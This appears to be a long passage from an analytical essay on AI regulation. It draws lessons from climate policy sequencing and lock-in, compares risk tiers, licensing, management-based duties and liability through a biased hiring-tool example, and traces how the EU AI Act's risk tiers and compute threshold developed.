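By the standard of Pahle and colleagues, the barrier and the stricter targets are well documented, but the evidence linking them is weaker. They say global markets now largely drive the fall in costs, so some of it might have happened without the German law, though German demand probably helped those markets grow. Their view that cheaper technology was "very likely" essential to the later targets is a judgement, and they present the case as a source of hypotheses.

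The law set no limit on new installations, and a surge of fairly costly solar projects followed. The surcharge that paid for the policy rose from €35.9 per megawatt hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013. After much public criticism, the government replaced the fixed tariff with a premium, which it later began to set by auction. By 2016 it had exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from all or part of the surcharge. Those exemptions probably kept heavy industry from turning against the law.

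Pahle and colleagues call the main danger of sequencing "bad lock-in". They cite anecdotal evidence that the German renewables industry now opposes replacing the support it receives with stricter carbon pricing, because that would threaten its business. The coalition that made the early policy possible may therefore obstruct the later one. New gas-fired power stations helped cut emissions in North America, but their owners could similarly resist deeper cuts. Concessions are not always permanent, however. EU governments first gave power companies free emission permits and later made them buy the permits at auction.

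### What the empirical tests found

Pahle and colleagues examined Germany and California, which are among the world's most active governments on climate. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked for the same pattern in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted national climate policies into six sectors and eight instrument types, such as regulation, subsidies, voluntary agreements and carbon pricing. For the 15 countries in the sample that had a national carbon price by the end of 2020, they worked out which instrument types usually came before others.

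Carbon pricing came last in every sector with the countries combined, and last in 12 of the 15 countries with the sectors combined. Regulation and subsidies tended to come early. The average gap between the other policies and the carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the EU countries to about 18 in Canada.

Linsenmeier and colleagues also counted how many of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector each country had used. Countries had used 29.5 on average when they adopted a carbon price, while countries without one had used an average of 23.9 by the end of 2020. The researchers then matched each adopter with a randomly chosen country that had no carbon price in the year of adoption, and repeated the matching 1,000 times. Adopters had used about 11 more combinations, a statistically significant difference.

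This is good evidence that carbon pricing usually comes late, but much weaker evidence that the earlier policies caused it, and Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that they did. When they controlled for national characteristics such as income and fossil fuel reserves, the link between the number of policies and carbon pricing became smaller and less significant. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that plans a carbon price may adopt subsidies first to prepare for it. The ordering of instruments is based only on countries that ended up with a carbon price, so it cannot show how often a country starts with subsidies and stops there. Five of the 15 countries adopted their carbon price through the same EU law, so these were hardly separate decisions.

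Countries that had used more types of policy tended to start with a higher carbon price, as the theory predicts, but this result was less robust. Countries that adopted a carbon price later had also needed fewer policies beforehand. Cheaper technology may explain that, or governments may have copied one another. Either way, a country can benefit from steps other countries took.

Researchers can examine causes more closely when they study only a few cases. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) traces two EU policies, the Emissions Trading System and the Renewable Energy Directive, using official documents, earlier research and interviews with 19 experts. The Directive sets targets and lets governments choose their own support schemes. The paper counts a policy as stricter if its targets rose, it covered more, or its design became better at reaching the targets.

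Emissions trading became stricter in all three ways. Under the 2003 law, each government set its own limit and gave away nearly all the permits. Governments favoured their own industries and handed out too many, so the price was low. The low price helped reformers because it showed that the scheme was affordable and let them argue that it did not work. Governments also grew tired of bargaining with their own companies, and did not resist when a 2009 reform created a single EU limit that would shrink by 1.74% a year. A 2018 reform raised that rate to 2.2% from 2021. Free permits also kept industry busy lobbying for more of them. One interviewee recalled that "all they would ask for in meetings was higher shares of free allocation".

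The renewables directive ran into more trouble. In 2009 the EU gave each country a binding target. Several governments had set their subsidies too high, and costs rose sharply. Spain, and later the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria, cut support so abruptly that their renewables industries lost many jobs. For 2030 the EU adopted a higher overall target, 32% of energy, but dropped the binding national targets. Some of the experts thought stronger monitoring would make up for this, while others saw a serious risk that countries would miss the target.

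The two policies developed in the same institutions, over the same years, for largely the same harm, so comparing them suggests that an instrument's design affects whether lawmakers can strengthen it later. Low initial costs and a way to compensate opponents helped. But the two policies influenced each other, and outside events such as the financial crisis affected both, so Leipprand and colleagues could not isolate the cause. They also chose cases in which they expected policy to become stricter. Eleven of their 19 interviewees were German, and most were officials, who may remember a messy reform as a process of learning.

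Seven interviewees described years of rivalry between supporters of renewables and supporters of carbon pricing, in which each camp saw the other's instrument as a threat to its own. This is the study's most awkward finding for sequencing theory, which predicts that supporters of renewables will become supporters of carbon pricing. It is what the theory of instrument constituencies would predict, since both camps wanted to protect the climate but each had grown attached to its own instrument. They have cooperated more recently, partly because renewables have become cheaper and reforms have made the two policies more compatible.

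### Is there a tonne in AI law?

Governments have used subsidies, standards, taxes and permits against climate change, and they can measure the effect of each in tonnes of greenhouse gas. Tonnes measure the cause of harms such as floods and failed harvests, not the harms themselves. But a tonne causes much the same warming wherever a company emits it, so tonnes are a fair guide to how much each policy helps. Without that measure, nobody could have shown that the first phase of emissions trading issued too many permits.

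Even in climate policy, a single measure misses some harms. Under emissions trading, a power station can buy permits and keep polluting, so the air nearby may not improve. Environmental justice groups in California opposed the state's trading scheme for this reason. The legislature later required the state to spend a quarter of the auction revenue in disadvantaged communities. In 2016 it also required the state to seek emissions cuts at facilities where they would improve the air nearby.

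AI law has no unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) argues that governance needs a measurable unit, and points to risk-weighted compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and the weighting would count more dangerous uses more heavily. Officials can measure compute fairly well, but two models trained with the same amount may do very different damage, so the usefulness of the measure would depend mostly on the weights. To set them, officials would still have to define which harms they care about and estimate how likely each one is.

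The article also warns that governments have only the next two or three years to act, because the rules they make now will last for a generation. If the rules will last that long, that is equally a reason not to rush into the wrong ones.

Some AI harms can be measured, such as crashes per million miles in driverless cars or false matches per thousand searches in facial recognition. Officials could introduce rules in stages against any one of these harms and check whether each stage worked. But they cannot add crashes, false matches and invasions of privacy together, so a statute that covers all of AI can become stricter without anyone being able to tell whether it has improved. Pahle and colleagues judge progress by how close a policy has come to a well-designed carbon price, and AI policy has no agreed goal of that kind.

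### Which barriers have a counterpart

The parallel between climate policy and AI law is closest for institutions. When emissions trading began, governments had no reliable data on what each company emitted, and they collected it during the pilot phase. AI regulators are also short of information and staff. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical commentary, points out that it is hard to find qualified experts for every small region of Europe. A modest reporting law could train officials for a stricter law later, if the reports covered the harm the stricter law was meant to prevent.

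Costs are distributed similarly too. AI companies are few and well organised, while people wrongly rejected for a job by software rarely know one another. Auditors whose work depended on one law might resist a better one, as the German renewables industry reportedly did. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* also warns that firms learn to satisfy regulatory categories without reducing the harm behind them. After a few years of that, a firm whose product fits into a low-risk class has good reason to defend the classes.

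Cost matters for AI, but the comparison with solar power is doubtful. Solar panels became cheaper because factories made many more of them, and each panel replaces some fossil electricity. Audits might also become cheaper with practice, but a test that suits one recruitment program may be useless for the next, and cheaper audits are only progress if audits prevent harm.

How much countries can free ride on each other's AI rules depends on the harm. A country that stops employers from using biased recruitment software protects its own job applicants, whatever other countries do. If it restricts a model that could help someone start a pandemic, it bears the burden alone and gains little unless others do the same. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, objects to treating climate change and AI as the same sort of long-term problem without asking where and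 when their effects fall. The same objection applies to treating all AI harms alike. Fear of losing business to other countries can still weaken both the recruitment rule and the pandemic rule.

The starting point of a sequence in AI law is also hard to identify. Pahle and colleagues concede that the choice of a first stage is arbitrary. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a combination of two older traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights, and see path dependence as one source of its difficulties. If they are right, a history that starts with the first draft of an AI law will miss earlier choices that shaped it.

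### Five outcomes to look for in bill histories

After lawmakers choose a first instrument, one of five things can happen to it. Only some of these outcomes are evidence of lock-in, and usually only if a further condition is met.

| Outcome | What the bill history shows | When it counts as lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Lawmakers return to the law and leave the type of duty unchanged | They had a better option and rejected it because of the cost of switching, or because people who depend on the old instrument resisted |
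| Layered upon | Lawmakers add new rules and leave the old ones in force | They would rather remove the old rules but cannot, so they work around them |
| Postponed | Lawmakers delay the date on which duties apply | Only if they keep delaying because they can neither apply the law nor repeal it |
| Put to a new purpose | The instrument stays but the harm it is meant to prevent changes | The instrument suits the new harm badly, and replacing it would cost too much |
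| Replaced | Lawmakers repeal the instrument and adopt a different type | Not for the instrument itself, though an old definition or category may survive in the new law |

One law can have several of these outcomes at once. Germany kept its subsidies for renewables, changed the way it set them, and added exemptions for industry. Whether this counts as replacing the fixed tariff depends on how narrowly one defines the instrument. For AI laws, the sensible test is whether the type of legal duty changed. Replacing a licence requirement with a duty to publish a report changes the instrument, but shortening the licence application form does not.

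Postponing part of a regulation can tighten or loosen it. In 2013 the EU delayed the auction of 900 million emission permits because there were too many on the market, which made the scheme tighter. Delaying companies' duties usually loosens regulation, at least for a while. The EU has postponed some duties under its AI Act, which may be a step towards weakening them or a way to allow time for preparation. Silicon Continent attributes the Act's survival to the EU's small budget, about 1% of national income, which leaves officials with little to do except legislate. That would explain why the EU keeps so much regulation, but not why it prefers risk tiers to some other kind.

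To show lock-in, a researcher needs proof similar to what Pahle and colleagues ask for in a successful sequence. Someone must have proposed an alternative that would now prevent the harm better, the first instrument must have created a particular cost or a group of defenders, and the alternative must have failed because of that cost or those defenders. Committee records and lobbying submissions can sometimes provide all of this proof, but the fact that a statute hasn't changed is not enough. If the law's duties never depended on a harm, people will also disagree about which alternative would be better.

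Most AI laws are too new to be a fair test of how hard early choices are to undo. Colorado's legislature replaced its risk-tier law before the law took effect, so it did not face many of the obstacles to removing an old one. A legislature that can drop a law before anyone has hired inspectors or trained as an auditor might not be able to ten years later.

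## What each legal tool assumes about harm

Licensing officials look for possible harms before a product is released, while courts wait until someone has been harmed. Each instrument therefore works only if someone knows about the harm at the right time. A legislature that chooses an instrument before defining the harm also decides, perhaps without noticing, which harms can be detected under the law and who bears the ones that go undetected. If the instrument is hard to remove, those decisions last too.

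### Treating a harm as a risk

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that the legal tools lawmakers have used most for AI rest on assumptions about harm. These tools are forms of risk regulation, which in Kaminski's main sense means laws that measure and reduce the chance of harm but largely accept some harm in return for the technology's benefits. Risk tiers and company impact assessments are examples. Kaminski found this approach in the draft EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law, two American bills and the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

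The argument's premise is that lawmakers can treat the same event as a harm or as a risk. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors treated her death as a harm that one person had done to another, and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a video, with negligent homicide. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Accident investigators saw a badly run system, because Uber had cut the staff in each car from two people to one and had overridden Volvo's automatic braking, which would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 tests by Volvo.

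Kaminski thinks the second account is in many ways more accurate, and lawmakers have good reasons to prefer it. Victims struggle to prove how software hurt them, and many losses are too small or too widely spread for anyone to sue over. A rule that applies before anyone is hurt can change the design for everyone. But people who think in terms of risk look ahead, consider whole populations, and prefer to work with numbers. They see Herzberg's death as one entry in the safety record of self-driving cars, and they have tacitly accepted that the cars will be on the road and will kill some people.

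Kaminski draws the second premise from this, arguing that a government that adopts risk regulation also takes on its "policy baggage", the habits and problems that risk regulation acquired in fields such as environmental and product safety law.

### The policy baggage

Some laws assume that people will use a technology. These laws, which Kaminski calls "techno-correctionist", a word she borrows from Jessica Eaglin, try to fix a system so that its use can go ahead. In 2019 researchers reported that a program US health systems used to choose patients for extra care was overlooking sick Black patients, which cut the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. The program estimated need from past spending, and Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers recommended a better measure and did not suggest scrapping the program, which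 seems reasonable, since a corrected version could direct care to people who need it.

The assumption is harder to defend for NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Kaminski cites research that found no scientific evidence that such monitoring programmes reduce overdose deaths, yet few people seriously propose ending them. Not all risk regulation makes this assumption. The draft AI Act banned some uses outright, and American rules forbid medicines and nuclear reactors until officials judge them safe enough. Kaminski criticises the lighter form of risk regulation that has become common in AI law.

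Risk regulation also works best on things that officials can count. They can set a limit for a toxic chemical more easily than they can tell a company how fair its software must be. They can count stolen identities, but not the loss of dignity or autonomy that surveillance causes. Analysts often calculated acceptable risk for an average person, typically a white man, and so overlooked people who differed from him. But counting can also reveal harm. No patient could have known that the health program was passing over Black people, which researchers discovered by comparing records. The harms that risk regulation addresses therefore depend a good deal on what officials decide to count.

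The third problem is that experts can end up making political decisions that look technical. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this the "science charade". When American regulators used animal studies to estimate how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat, they divided the animal dose by one hundred, a figure based more on intuition than on science. The draft AI Act left much of its technical detail to private standards bodies. A committee of engineers could therefore decide how large a gap between older and younger job applicants is acceptable, a question that a parliament might have debated in public.

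Budish (2021) warns in *AI's Risky Business* that "risk" covers two different methods, one based on calculation and the other on discussion among the people affected. The choice between them determines which harms matter and which experts are heard. Nearly a third of the 35 or so sets of AI principles that Budish reviewed centred on risk, but none of those adequately explained how to measure it under uncertainty. Budish prefers discussion, and accepts that companies would find the results less predictable.

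Finally, risk regulation usually pays nothing to the people it fails to protect. Kaminski thinks this also deprives regulators of information, because they learn from lawsuits where their rules have failed. Without lawsuits, officials who want to keep rules up to date may rely on the industry's advice and come to serve its interests. The draft AI Act gave individuals no rights. The final Act lets people complain to an authority and, for some decisions, ask for an explanation, but it contains no compensation scheme.

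A country can have both risk regulation and lawsuits, and none of the laws Kaminski studied protects companies from being sued. But regulation sometimes displaces liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices blocked injury claims under state law.

Kaminski argues that governments should keep risk regulation, because other legal tools also fit AI's harms badly. Kaminski recommends that they use more of the tools risk regulation offers, including bans and licences, and consider adding individual rights and liability. The argument draws on experience in other fields and a close reading of legal texts. This is good evidence of which harms these laws could miss, but it cannot show how many people they have failed to protect.

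### Four models of risk regulation

Two laws can both regulate risk and still make companies answer to quite different people. Kaminski distinguishes four models, which lawmakers often mix.

| Model | Where it comes from | Who checks the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | US agencies, 1960s to 1980s | An agency that measures harms and weighs costs against benefits | Harms that nobody can measure drop out |
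| Democratic oversight | US environmental law, which requires a public study before a project starts | The public, who can read the study and object | A developer can disclose a danger and go ahead anyway |
| Allocation by risk | Britain's Hampton Report of 2005 | A central regulator that scores firms or activities and inspects the riskiest most | Whatever gets a low score gets little attention |
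| Enterprise risk management | Companies' own internal practice | Mainly the company's managers | Outsiders may never see the results |

Most AI laws follow one of the last two models, according to Kaminski, though drafters often do not say which they intend. The confusion is clearest with company impact assessments, which are public documents under the democratic model, files for the regulator under allocation by risk, and possibly internal memos under enterprise risk management. A campaign group can therefore succeed in getting impact assessments required but have no access to them.

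If companies publish their full assessments, managers may write less frankly about faults because customers will read about them. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 US bill, proposed a compromise in which the full assessments would stay private but the Federal Trade Commission would publish an annual report and a database of extracts. Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks for the public's sake if no outsider can check.

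Regulators may also be assessing harm to their own goals rather than to the people an AI system affects. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, British officials adopted risk-based regulation in the 1990s partly in response to complaints of over-regulation, and the literature now mostly treats risk as a threat to the regulator's objectives. If an agency's objective is an orderly market, a hiring tool that turns away older workers may score as low risk. The paper argues that risk categories tend to reproduce prevailing ideas about whose interests matter most.

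### Harms that no single system causes

Recent work has questioned whether regulators can attribute harm to a single system. *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out that one harm can involve several systems and several victims. It treats harms as concrete evidence of where AI has already done damage, and suggests using their severity to decide what to address first.

Suppose five hospitals each use an AI agent to order medicines. One agent orders a little extra of a drug, the others notice falling stocks and do the same, and the drug runs out. Each order was sensible, so an inspector who examined the agents one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them.

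*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts multi-agent systems by who is in charge. A single organisation may run all the agents, several may run them under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. Each step leaves any one organisation less able to apply the controls. The report also describes harms that arise from many reasonable actions, where no one's contribution is decisive enough for a victim to seek redress from them.

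The agents' behaviour can also change. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) suggests that agents not designed to do harm may pick up bad behaviour by imitating one another. It calls groups of agents "two-layered black boxes" because outsiders can't see clearly into either the individual agents or their interactions. *Operational Agency* (2026), which is about tracing legal blame, considers platforms built for agents to meet, one of which reportedly had 1.5 million agents. If an agent does damage with a strategy it learned from thousands of others, nobody may be able to trace the damage to one person's choices.

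These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and much of the evidence is still thin. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that rules for one use can push harm into less visible places, but it relies on the theory of complex systems and measures no actual cases. Still, the difficulty is real for risk tiers, which require a system to classify, and for liability, which requires somebody to sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it uncertain whether liability can cope with AI, because victims cannot easily trace a harm to a design choice, and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deploying organisations and users.

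### The case for leaving the harm open

If officials cannot list the harms in advance, perhaps they should not try. Coglianese and Crum make the best argument for this view in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025).

Coglianese and Crum argue that a regulator writes a rule by generalising, which requires a fairly stable class of products with known problems and causes. AI tools have different purposes, designs and training data, and many change after release. No single design standard could have prevented all three of the harms they give as examples: the Arizona crash, the suicide of a 14-year-old girl to whom social media had recommended content about self-harm, and software that labelled Black people as gorillas.

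Fixed rules can also backfire. A privacy rule or a ban on using data on race could keep a company from testing for racial bias, and even under such a ban a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes. Regulators usually know less about a tool than the firm that built it.

Coglianese and Crum therefore recommend management-based regulation, which requires a firm to look for possible failures, write a plan to prevent them, carry it out, check the results and correct the plan. Regulators or outside auditors inspect the paperwork. Coglianese and Crum compare this to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as somebody holds the other end. They would use thicker leashes for more dangerous tools and for tools that have caused problems before, and no leash for tools such as film recommenders, where the worst outcome is a bad suggestion.

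On this view, leaving the harm undefined is a strength of the law. When harms are hidden or hard to define, a management duty makes the people who know the tool best search for them, and Coglianese and Crum think it may often be "the only practical option". This also partly answers Kaminski, since a firm's own staff may notice harms that an official with a checklist would miss. Coglianese and Crum allow for fixed rules alongside the management duty where a danger is well understood. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to users who ask about self-harm.

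Management-based regulation has worked in other fields. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after food companies had to write safety plans. Firms in both fields were free to choose their methods, but the government already knew what it wanted to prevent, and officials could measure pollution or count illnesses. These cases are decent evidence for letting firms choose their methods, but much weaker evidence for regulating this way before the harm is defined.

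Coglianese and Crum admit that firms may just "go through the motions", so they want continuing audits. But an auditor needs something to audit against, and if the law mentions no harm, a firm could produce an excellent plan for managing its least important problems. Coglianese and Crum also expect the regulator to refine a problem statement, including the range of possible harms, before it specifies what firms must do, so their position is closer to the textbook order than the metaphor suggests.

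The Arizona crash, which both articles discuss, can support either side. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have told Uber to do more testing at night. Kaminski mentions that five days before the crash, an Uber manager emailed executives urging them to put a second person back in the cars. Someone at the firm saw the danger, as management-based regulation predicts, but that was not enough to prevent the crash. Management-based regulation also relies on a single firm to manage the risk, so it is of little use for harms that arise between several firms' agents.

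### One rejected applicant under four instruments

Suppose a vendor sells many employers software that screens job applications. The software was trained on past hiring records, in which most successful applicants were young. It passes 30 of every 100 applicants under 40, but only 18 of every 100 equally qualified applicants over 40. If 1,000 older people apply, it passes 180 instead of 300, so 120 people lose a chance they should have had, though these figures don't identify them. One of them is a 58-year-old bookkeeper who is rejected within an hour and given no reason.

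#### A voluntary code

Under a voluntary code, the vendor's duty begins with its own promise. If the code mentions bias by race and sex but not age, the vendor has promised nothing about age bias. If it does mention age, the vendor must find the gap but usually doesn't have to tell anyone else about it. Either way, the bookkeeper gets nothing. In the United States, a public promise can still have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against untrue claims about a technology, but the commission would first have to discover that the claim was untrue. The code doesn't reveal the vendor's test results or anything about vendors who never signed.

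#### Risk tiers

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, and that use triggers legal duties before anyone has applied for a job. Once these duties, which have been postponed, apply, the vendor will have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how likely they are, and register the system. Authorities will then monitor the market, and employers will report serious incidents.

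The vendor is therefore the first party that must know about the harm, and its list of risks should include age discrimination. But suppose the vendor reduces the gap from 12 percentage points to 4, and the relevant standard accepts that. The tool now passes 260 of the 1,000 older applicants, and 40 people still lose a chance, but the vendor's file records the result as a success. The bookkeeper may be able to complain or ask for an explanation, but would have to bring a case under ordinary discrimination law to get any money. An employer is also unlikely to report one more rejection as a serious incident.

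#### Licensing

Licensing begins when the vendor wants to sell, and the agency must know about the harm before it writes the test. If the test covers age, the software stays off the market until the vendor fixes it. The bookkeeper then gets a fair reading and never learns that anything was wrong, which is the best result of the four. If the test leaves age out, employers are reassured about a faulty product, and in the United States the licence might even give the vendor a defence, as federal regulation did for the device maker in *Riegel*.

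A licence also describes the tool as it was when it was tested, and Coglianese and Crum stress that such tools change. Kaminski favours conditional licences, which a regulator can withdraw if a company breaks the terms, but found hardly any in AI laws. The agency would not see the older applicants whom a better tool would have chosen if it were not still waiting for approval.

#### Liability

Liability begins with the rejection, and the bookkeeper must be the one to suspect that something was wrong with it. *Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard the next steps are. A man who says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs is suing the company whose software screened the applications. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that Workday argued it was not the applicants' employer, but the court let the claims proceed because Workday could be acting as the employers'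 agent. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go forward for a group that may include millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

The applicants rely on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others. They do not have to show that anyone meant to exclude them. The theory suits the bookkeeper's case because the evidence is the gap between 30 and 18. But two federal appeals courts have held that the US age discrimination statute does not give job applicants this protection. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive (2026) reported.

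Lin also dismissed one applicant's disability claim, with permission to refile, because the plaintiffs had not described how the software discriminated against disabled people. Their new complaint pointed to employment gaps and medical leave. In June, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the company must also face claims under California law. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools are not trained to use or identify age. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

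Officials could help applicants with the evidence, but they have been pulling back. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the US employment regulator had deleted its guidance on bias in AI hiring tools, and that President Trump had ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.

If the bookkeeper wins, the court can award money and declare that the vendor did wrong, which none of the other instruments offers. But most of the 120 will probably never sue, because they will assume that a better candidate got the job.

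The four instruments can fill one another's gaps. Applicants who sue lack facts about how the software works, and a vendor regulated under risk tiers has to collect those facts. Whether the applicants see them depends on which of Kaminski's four models the legislature had in mind.

### Can an instrument be neutral about harm?

A duty to manage risks assumes less about the harm than some other instruments do. It would read much the same if the legislature were worried about teenage suicide instead of hiring, so it fails the last part of the three-question test, which asks whether a different harm would have led to a different instrument. Coglianese and Crum would see this openness as a reason to adopt the duty.

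A rule that leaves firms to identify harms themselves still isn't neutral, because they will find the ones that show up in their data and cost little to fix. Even a duty to report every incident misses the bookkeeper's rejection, because nobody involved regards it as an incident.

Naming a harm isn't neutral either, since a law against age bias in hiring draws attention away from bias against disabled people. But critics can read a named harm in the bill and argue with it. When the choice of instrument determines which harms the law covers, critics have to work out for themselves whom it will overlook, usually after the legislature has voted.

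## How the EU's risk tiers changed after 2021

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by use. It banned the sale of systems for a few practices and placed many duties on makers of high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or policing. Chatbots required a notice to users, and most other AI had no new duties. Over the next five years, legislators added to these tiers, narrowed them in places and delayed the most demanding one, but did not replace them.

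### Models without a fixed use

A program that screens job applications has a specific use, so an official can check whether that use is on a list of high-risk uses. A general-purpose AI model can screen applications, write a poem or summarise a police file, and its developer may not know which of these tasks its customers will want. If legislators treated a model as high-risk because somebody might use it for recruitment, nearly every such model would be high-risk. If they waited until somebody used it that way, the duties could fall on a small software firm that had bought access to the model and knew little about its training.

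EU governments first tried to extend the high-risk tier to general-purpose AI systems. Their common position of December 2022, the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act*, would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that companies build into high-risk ones. The Commission would specify how in a later act, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The governments therefore agreed on the instrument before the Commission had assessed how it would work for these systems.

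The same position tied the high-risk class a little more closely to harm. The governments added a filter that exempted a listed system from the duties if it was unlikely to cause serious violations of rights or other significant risks. The Act still contains a version of that filter.

In comments on the plan a week earlier, on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) had argued that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". This was a fair description of a scheme that sorted AI by use, but it was also an early sign that the tiers were shaping the debate, since their logic had become a reason to limit what the law covered.

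Legislators overrode the objection in the compromise of December 2023. They kept the risk tiers and added separate rules for general-purpose models, JD Supra reported. All providers of these models have transparency and copyright duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks. These duties apply to the company that makes the model, whatever its customers do with it.

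### What the computing threshold measures

Under the European Commission's official online text of *Article 51*, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Officials presume that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) to train it. The total includes the initial training, later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data.

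Engineers often estimate the computation used in initial training by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) rounds this to 4 × 10²⁵. A model trained on the same amount of text would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

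Training compute measures the developer's effort, but legislators used it as a stand-in for what a model can do. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls it only "one of the relevant approximations". Legislators then treated high capability as a sign of systemic risk. *Recital 110* gives an explicitly open-ended list of the harms they had in mind, including major accidents, biological weapons, cyberattacks, damage to elections and discriminatory content.

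The three-question test gives a mixed result here. Legislators did name harms, and a provider's duty to assess and reduce risks depends on them to some extent, but the trigger for that duty does not. If legislators had worried only about discriminatory content, they could have kept the same 10²⁵ threshold, even though models far below it can also discriminate.

The threshold is practical because developers have to reserve computing power in advance, so they usually know early that a model will cross it. They must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The threshold also gives an office with few staff a way to decide which models to examine. For that reason, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that it will matter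 more than the word "presumption" suggests.

A provider can still contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as presenting a systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data, its number of users and the tools it can operate.

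*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds a deeper problem in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Under what the paper describes as the prevailing reading, a danger counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Older image generators used to make fake nude pictures would fall outside the definition, however many victims they had. A model could also drop out of the class because newer ones had overtaken it, without becoming any safer. The paper accepts that a threshold can sensibly spare small companies or give officials a clear line, but objects that the law confuses the models worth supervising with those that can cause widespread harm.

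Companies did not get a narrower account of the harms until July 2025, about a year after the Act entered into force. The Code of Practice that experts wrote to help providers comply specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them. Providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* questions whether this will reliably lead them to include discrimination.

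The computing power used to train a model may also become a worse guide to its capability, because developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when somebody uses it (inference scaling). *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, which might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computing power to answer. The paper adds that many of the techniques available then stopped helping beyond a certain point. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the EU threshold still took no account of computing power in use. The Commission can update the threshold without a new law, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026.

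### Duties that waited for technical standards

The high-risk tier had a fairly clear list of uses, but its duties were vague. Makers of these systems must reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable, and the systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major framework for AI, including the EU's, has stated what "acceptable risk" means in measurable terms.

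Technical standards were supposed to fill much of the gap. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies in which national committees agree on industrial standards, to write them. Once the Commission has checked a standard and published a reference to it, officials presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's *Standardisation request* covers the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, which deal with matters such as risk management, data and accuracy. Companies may comply in another way, but then they must show that they meet the requirements.

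For decades, the EU has regulated toys and lifts by having legislators set the aims and engineers supply the details, which can be updated as technology changes. But toymakers already knew a good deal about how toys injure children. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay in AI standards partly to requirements that no existing international work covered, and partly to the difficulty of reaching agreement in one of the largest European standards committees in memory.

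Without a standard, the vendor of the recruitment software described earlier must guess how far to close the gap between younger and older applicants, and an inspector has no agreed measure to apply. When legislators leave such questions to a committee, a late standard delays part of the definition of the harm. Standard-setting also affects who has a say, and the European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is.

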